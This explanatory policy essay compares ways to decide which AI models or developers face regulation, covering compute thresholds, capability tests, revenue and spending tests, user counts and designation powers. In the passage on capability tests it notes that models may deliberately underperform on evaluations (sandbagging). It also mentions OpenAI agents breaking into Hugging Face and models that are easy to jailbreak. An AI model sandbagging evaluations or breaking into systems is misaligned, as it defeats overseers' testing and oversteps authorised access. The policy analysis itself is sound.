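The EU's Digital Services Act (2022) puts its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines that average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, as Lacourt explains in *European Commission designates Whatsapp as a VLOP under the DSA* (2026). That is about a tenth of the EU's population. These services must assess and reduce the risks they pose to children, public health, elections and basic rights, and pay for independent audits.

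The number of users measures reach, which is a large part of the danger when the harm comes from spreading illegal or damaging material. It doesn't measure how harmful the material is. The threshold goes out of date only as fast as the population changes, and the Act requires the European Commission to adjust it if the EU's population grows or shrinks by at least 5%.

The main drawback is that nobody knows a service's user count until the service has spread. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a 'Very Large Online Platform'* (2026) reports that OpenAI declared 120 million monthly users of ChatGPT in the EU in October 2025, and that the European Commission hoped to decide on ChatGPT's status by the end of March 2026. The Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* announced the designation on 31 August 2026. By then OpenAI had declared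 159.1 million users, three and a half times the threshold. The extra duties apply from January 2027, about 15 months after the first declaration.

Part of the delay comes from deciding what to count. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that the Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine because it can search the web. Agence Europe's *WhatsApp named 26th Very Large Online Platform by DSA* recounts that the threshold covers WhatsApp's public channels but not its private messages, so the Commission had to separate the two groups of users before it could act. The companies supply the figures, and the Commission publishes them without endorsing how they were calculated.

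Enforcement adds further delay. The Commission designated the online shop Temu in May 2024 and fined it €200 million two years later for failing to assess the risks of illegal products. A service can also leave the list. The Commission removed the video site Stripchat in May 2025, and the site's extra duties ended four months later. An AI model can't drop back below a compute threshold, because its training total never falls.

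### Where training compute fits

| Number | Does it measure the hazard? | Can anyone know it in advance? | How fast does it age? | Who updates it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer speed | No, only a correlate of military usefulness | Yes, from the design | Within months to a few years | US President, with a report to Congress |
| Encryption key length | Nearly, if the method has no other weakness | Yes, from the design | Within a few years | US President and Commerce Department |
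| Significant quantity | Yes, approximately | Yes, by measuring the material | Hardly at all | IAEA, under pressure from its members |
| Monthly users | Partly, because it measures reach | No, only after the service has spread | As fast as the population changes | European Commission |
| Training compute | No, only a correlate of capability | Yes, before training starts | Within a few years | State legislature in California, European Commission in the EU |

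Training compute most resembles computer speed. Both count arithmetic operations, which are harmless in themselves, and both are used as proxies for abilities that also depend on many other things. A company can calculate either number from its own plans. In both cases, ordinary commercial progress makes a threshold obsolete, and governments have given weak reasons for the thresholds they chose. The two are also defended in similar ways. Supporters of MTOPS, the measure of computer speed, argued that an imperfect benchmark was better than none and that the government could raise the threshold as technology improved.

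Compute thresholds least resemble limits on computer speed in how they treat clusters. A buyer could avoid such a limit by linking many slow machines, but a developer can't avoid a compute threshold this way, because the law counts the operations on all the machines together. The nearest equivalent for AI is to shift work to steps the law doesn't count, for example by distilling a larger model or using more compute on each answer.

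The main fault of an old MTOPS limit was that it covered harmless machines, which the government could fix by raising the limit. An old compute threshold can also miss dangerous models, and raising the threshold makes it miss more of them.

However, mistakes do less harm with a compute threshold. An exporter above the MTOPS limit could lose a sale if the government refused a licence, whereas a developer above a compute threshold can still sell its model and mostly faces testing and reporting duties.

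US presidents revised the rules limiting computer speed seven times between 1993 and January 2002, while neither California nor the EU has yet changed its compute threshold. Congress made revision harder with the 1997 law, which required a report and a waiting period for each change. In January 2001, President Clinton said he wanted to end the controls because no meaningful standard existed, but the law required him to keep them.

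The US government took much longer to replace the measure than to raise the limit. A Stanford study for the government concluded in 1995 that MTOPS was a poor basis for export controls. The government then raised the limit six times before replacing the measure in 2006. Lowering California's limit from 10^26 to 10^25 would likewise change which models the law covers without making training compute a better measure of what they can do.

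## What could replace a compute threshold or work beside it?

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to change SB 53's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The department can propose a different number of operations or a different measure altogether. The US government took eleven years to replace MTOPS after experts had criticised it, and California's procedure could work faster.

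### What a good trigger needs

SB 53 gives the department several criteria. Where possible, a developer should be able to tell before training or release whether the law will apply to it. This should be simple to determine, and somebody other than the developer should be able to check it. Bommasani and colleagues recommended similar criteria three months before the law passed. They cite earlier AI rules in New York, under which companies decided for themselves whether the rules applied, and many did nothing.

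Legislators also care about how a trigger affects small developers and how well it tracks risk. SB 53 spares small developers its heavier duties by reserving them for "well-resourced" developers. It is weaker at tracking risk, because the department must keep the definition of a frontier model focused on the most advanced models, which may not be the only dangerous ones.

The table compares the main candidates, partly following a rough ranking by Heim and Koessler.

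| Trigger | Does it track risk? | Known before training? | Can outsiders check it? | Cost of measuring | Effect on small developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Roughly | Yes | Partly, from cloud records | Low | Exempts most, but fewer as computing gets cheaper |
| Capability tests | Better than compute | No | Yes, with access to the model | High | Covers any with a dangerous model |
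| Effective compute | As well as the performance measure behind it | No | With difficulty | Medium | Covers those with very efficient methods |
| Revenue | Poorly | Yes | Yes, from accounts | Low | Exempts them |
| Research spending | Roughly | Yes | Yes, with an audit | Low to medium | Exempts them |
| Number of users | Well for some harms | No | Partly | Medium | Exempts them until they become popular |

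An estimate of the risk itself would be the most direct trigger, and Newsom seemed to want something like it when he vetoed SB 1047. But the risk is hard to estimate because there is little history to go on and a general-purpose model might do harm in a huge number of ways. Heim and Koessler conclude that risk estimates should inform decisions about safeguards but are too immature to determine them, and that they take too much work to serve as a first filter.

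### Capability thresholds

Many AI companies already use capability thresholds in their safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with such policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Typical thresholds are the ability to help someone develop a biological weapon, assist a serious cyberattack, or automate AI research. Companies test whether a model is approaching one of these thresholds and, if it is, protect its weights more strictly or limit who can use it.

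The law has similar rules for other products. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of children's products in the US, which may contain no more than 100 parts per million of lead in any part a child can reach. A laboratory can measure lead by a standard method, but AI researchers do not agree on how to test for dangerous abilities, or even on a single test of mathematics.

In Heim and Koessler's ranking, capability tests track risk better than training compute does, and thresholds based on either would need updating about equally often. Compute does better on every other criterion.

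A serious drawback of capability tests is that a model has to exist before anyone can test it. A law that relied only on test results could not require a developer to secure its computers before training began. Researchers have tried to forecast capabilities, but their forecasts differ widely.

Tests can also miss an ability. Small changes in the wording of a question can greatly change a model's performance, and users may later find better ways to prompt it. If a model completes a dangerous task in 1% of attempts, testers who try 100 times have a 37% chance of never seeing it succeed (0.99^100). They would need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. A developer might also deceive testers by choosing easy tests or training its model to do badly, and a model might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.

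Finally, somebody has to decide which models to test. Toh and Jain (2026) note in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that public repositories hold millions of models. If a thorough evaluation cost $100,000, testing 10,000 of them would cost $1 billion. Capability testing therefore needs a cheaper filter to select the models. Heim and Koessler call the debate over whether capability tests are better than compute thresholds "misguided".

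California's legislators combined compute and capability thresholds while drafting SB 53. According to the California Assembly, a committee added a requirement that large developers publish capability thresholds and disclose when a model exceeded them. Training compute and revenue still determined which developers counted as large.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, write and update a definition based on dangerous capabilities. This definition would be better than one based on compute if CAISI could measure those capabilities reliably. But Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the main purpose of regulation, for now, is to find out whether models have dangerous properties. A law that applied only after somebody had demonstrated such a property would come too late for that.

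A capability threshold can also miss weak safeguards. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that DeepSeek's models fell below California's compute threshold, although CAISI had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safety rules) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Capability tests would not have revealed this difference, so a regulator would have to test the models' safeguards separately.

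### Effective compute and composite scores

A law could keep counting operations but adjust the count for better training methods. A threshold based on this adjusted count, called effective compute, would stay closer to a fixed level of ability. But it would be hard to agree on how large the adjustment should be.

Suppose a law set a threshold of 10^26 operations, adjusted for gains in training efficiency since October 2023, and a developer used 2 × 10^24 operations and typical methods to train a model in October 2026. If efficiency had improved threefold a year, the model's effective compute would be 27 times the actual number of operations, or 5.4 × 10^25, and the model would be exempt. If efficiency had improved sixfold a year, its effective compute would be 216 times the actual number, or 4.3 × 10^26, and the law would apply. Both rates come from published studies.

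A regulator could measure a particular developer's efficiency instead of assuming an average, but would first have to choose a measure of performance. Loss changes smoothly but is a poor guide to practical abilities. Benchmarks are closer to practical use, though they are easier to manipulate. The regulator would also have to decide whether to test the model before or after fine-tuning, and whether to let it reason step by step. Publishing the result might reveal how good a company's secret methods were.

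Heim and Koessler therefore advise against using effective compute in regulation for now, although they consider it promising. Companies can already use it to decide when to test a model during training. Heim and Koessler think it could become the "GDP per capita" of AI performance if researchers agreed on a fixed set of benchmarks.

Instead of counting operations, a law could use a composite score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index and cover every model that scored above 150, the score of GPT-5. Such a score is harder to distort than a single benchmark and would capture gains from reinforcement learning or distillation. But it is available only after training, and it measures general ability, so it could miss a model that was unusually good at one dangerous task. Someone would also have to control the formula. A model's score can change when researchers add benchmarks and refit the scale,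 so the law would have to specify which version applied.

Hooker's proposed index would combine compute with other measures of risk. This makes sense in principle because no single number measures everything that makes a model dangerous. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer based on Hooker's essay, also recommends additional measures and thresholds that change over time. Cohere develops AI models, so it has an interest in these rules. The primer contrasts compute thresholds with the medical threshold for low birth weight, where strong evidence links the number to harm. An AI risk index would need similar evidence to justify how much weight it gives each measure.

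How an index combines its parts also matters. For example, an index could score each part from 0 to 100, then give 40% of the weight to compute, 40% to tests of dangerous abilities and 20% to the number of users.

| Model | Compute | Dangerous abilities | Users | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model that is very good at hacking | 20 | 90 | 10 | 46 |
| Large, popular model that is poor at hacking and biology | 90 | 20 | 90 | 62 |

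With a cut-off of 50, the law would cover the second model and miss the first, because low scores for compute and users offset its high score for dangerous abilities. Different weights would fix this case but might cause a similar mistake elsewhere. An index used to find dangerous models should therefore have a separate limit for each serious danger.

### Revenue and research spending

Revenue is easy to check, and a company usually knows before training a model whether its revenue in the previous year exceeded a limit. An Assembly committee added a revenue test to SB 53 to avoid overburdening start-ups. The test does this well, but a company can build a dangerous model before it sells anything.

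Bommasani and colleagues advised California against general tests of company size. They noted that DeepSeek was small but influential, and that even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI could look small by measures such as number of employees. A size test might also cover a huge company in another industry that was only experimenting with AI. SB 53 avoids this last problem because its revenue test applies only to companies that also meet the compute threshold.

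Research spending is closer than training compute to what regulators want to know. California's SB 27 sets a threshold of more than $1 billion a year spent on frontier AI research, including computing and staff pay. Spending rises before a model is finished, and it includes the experiments, synthetic data and failed training runs that a compute count for one model can leave out.

But someone must decide which spending counts as frontier research. Lifland and colleagues warn that SB 27 counts only research on models above 10^25 operations. A developer that spent $1.5 billion on research, including $600 million on smaller models, would have a total of $900 million under the bill and be exempt. Independent checks of developers' reports would not start until October 2028, 18 months after the limits on research took effect. Covered developers might also let start-ups do research for them, since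 start-ups could use the leading models without the same limits.

These problems seem easier to fix than those of capability tests. Legislators could count all AI research spending by a company and its affiliates, and accountants already know how to audit spending. They would still have to separate spending on AI research from related costs, such as the cost of serving customers on the same chips.

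### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would make companies the main subject of regulation, for example those whose yearly spending on AI research or computing passes a certain amount. They note that governments often regulate this way in finance and insurance, where companies keep inventing risky products. The Federal Reserve, for instance, supervises US banks with at least $250 billion in assets more closely than smaller ones.

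A company-based law avoids some awkward questions about counting compute. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, so a regulator has to decide whether the repeated work counts twice. If a model keeps learning after its release, the regulator has to decide whether everything it does for customers counts as training. A model above the threshold might also design a more efficient architecture, which the developer could use to train a successor below the threshold. A company-based law would cover the developer in all these cases.

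A law that applied to companies rather than individual models would also have suited the events of 2026 better. It could have covered all of Anthropic's Claude models, including those trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and the unreleased prototype that OpenAI was testing when its agents broke into Hugging Face. It could also require companies to guard against sabotage by employees.

However, the regulator would still need to decide which of the company's models required expensive tests. A large company may train hundreds of small models, and testing all of them thoroughly would waste effort. A company-based law could use compute or a quick capability test to select models for thorough testing, and a mistake in that selection would matter less. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave the choice of duties open and accept that some may depend on a model's properties.

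The main objection is that a small company may build a cheap but dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan limit their proposal to the largest developers, of which they count five to ten in the United States, and do not claim that it should be the only kind of AI regulation. Their approach works well for dangers that appear first at the companies that spend the most, but less well once others catch up. If training efficiency improved tenfold a year, an ability that first required a $125 million training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $12.5 million to reproduce a year later and $1.25 million the year after that, even if the price of computing did not fall. By then, many companies with small budgets could build the model, and a $1 billion spending test would exempt them all.

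### Users and designation

A threshold based on the number of users suits harms that grow with use, such as biased hiring decisions or accidents caused by a common fault. It does not cover a model stolen before release, and the developer of an open model may not know how many people use it. Bommasani and colleagues add that the type of use matters as much as the amount. A model that a thousand employers use to choose job applicants may affect more lives than one that a million people use to write jokes.

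User counts also become available late. In ChatGPT's case under the EU's Digital Services Act, the delay was 15 months. That may be acceptable for a harm that builds up gradually, but it would be too long for a model that could help with a biological weapon.

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission use the seven criteria in Annex XIII to designate a model as a systemic risk even if it was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. A panel of scientific experts can also alert the Commission to a model that may qualify. If researchers found that a model trained with 10^24 operations was exceptionally good at designing viruses, the EU could impose duties on its developer without changing the law.

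This power is the best available way to deal with dangerous models that are cheap to train, but it has two drawbacks. A small developer can't be sure in advance whether the strictest duties will apply to its model. Also, developers below the threshold don't have to notify the Commission, so it would have to learn about the danger from public test results, outside researchers and reports of accidents, and its small AI unit would have to find time to investigate. California could give a state agency a similar power, but the agency would need its own experts.

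### "Both/and" or "either/or"

A law that uses several measures has to specify whether it covers developers that meet all of them or any one of them. SB 27 covers only developers that meet both its compute test and its spending test. Each added condition exempts more developers when all are required and covers more when one is enough.

Toh and Jain propose an either/or rule for deciding who may use an AI system. They would assess each system's capability, its autonomy, the consequences of errors in its field, and its purpose and safety record. Its highest level on any of these would determine how strictly to control access. High training compute could raise a system's level, but low compute could not lower it. A small model that could acquire resources and run copies of itself might therefore face the strictest controls.

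The table compares two rules using three invented developers. The first rule is SB 27's. The second would cover any developer whose model used more than 10^25 operations or showed a dangerous ability in an independent test.

| Developer | Training compute of best model | AI research spending in past year | Dangerous ability? | Both/and: above 10^25 and over $1 billion | Either/or: above 10^25 or dangerous in a test |
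|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory | 8 × 10^25 | $4 billion | Yes | Covered | Covered |
| Start-up with an open model | 6 × 10^24 | $60 million | Yes | Exempt | Covered, if somebody tests the model |
| Translation company | 2 × 10^25 | $150 million | No | Exempt | Covered |

The both/and rule misses the start-up's dangerous model. The either/or rule can cover that model, but only if somebody tests it, which the start-up has no duty to do while it is exempt. The either/or rule also covers the translation company's harmless model.

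Which mistake is worse depends on what the law requires. If it required only a short report costing $100,000, covering the translation company would do little harm. If it required audits and tests costing $5 million a year, they would take more than 3% of that company's research budget, compared with about 0.1% of the large laboratory's. A sensible law could use an either/or rule for cheap duties, such as notification and a first round of tests, and a both/and rule for costly ones. The both/and rule would need an exception so that costly duties still applied to a small developer whose model had failed a test, since the start-up in the example might need strong safeguards despite its budget.

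SB 53 and AB 1 partly follow this design. Compute alone triggers their lighter duties, while the heavier ones also depend on the company's size. But neither the current law nor the bill's compute threshold would cover the start-up.

### Keeping the rule up to date

Lawmakers could avoid voting regularly on a new threshold by tying it to the model trained with the most compute. The law might, for example, cover every model trained with at least a tenth as much. Kumar and Manning expect about 14 to 16 new models a year to meet this test, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. Such a rule would cover most of the money spent on training. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, accounted for about 90% of the training compute of the notable models in Kumar and Manning's data.

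But to set a threshold relative to the largest model, the regulator would have to know how much compute that model used. Two published estimates for GPT-4.5 are 6.4 × 10^25 and about 4 × 10^27 operations, so a threshold at a tenth of its compute could be 6.4 × 10^24 or about 4 × 10^26, a more than sixtyfold difference. One company could also raise the threshold for all its rivals by training one very large model. Basing the threshold on the whole distribution of new models, as Hooker suggests, would make it less sensitive to one extreme case. Fixing the number once a year would let developers know which threshold applied before they started training.

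Scheduled reviews are simpler, but their value depends on how quickly any needed change follows. Heim and Koessler recommend checking at least every couple of months whether a threshold needs to change. SB 53 requires a review only once a year, and changing the threshold then takes legislation. A bill based on the first recommendations and passed in autumn 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. If efficiency improves threefold to tenfold a year, the compute needed for a given ability would by then be between a third and a tenth of what it was when the department made its recommendations.

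A regulator with the power to amend the threshold could act sooner. The Center for Data Innovation contrasts SB 53's yearly review with the EU's AI Act, which lets the Commission itself change the threshold in response to better algorithms or more efficient hardware. Heim and Koessler point out, however, that more efficient hardware does not change the risk of a model trained with a given amount of compute. So far the Commission has left the threshold at 10^25.

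The two methods can work together. A threshold could automatically track the most heavily trained models each year, while a regulator could override the result if it learned that smaller models were dangerous or larger ones safe. Heim and Koessler support this power even for thresholds that update automatically. Bommasani and colleagues would also let policymakers replace the measure itself.
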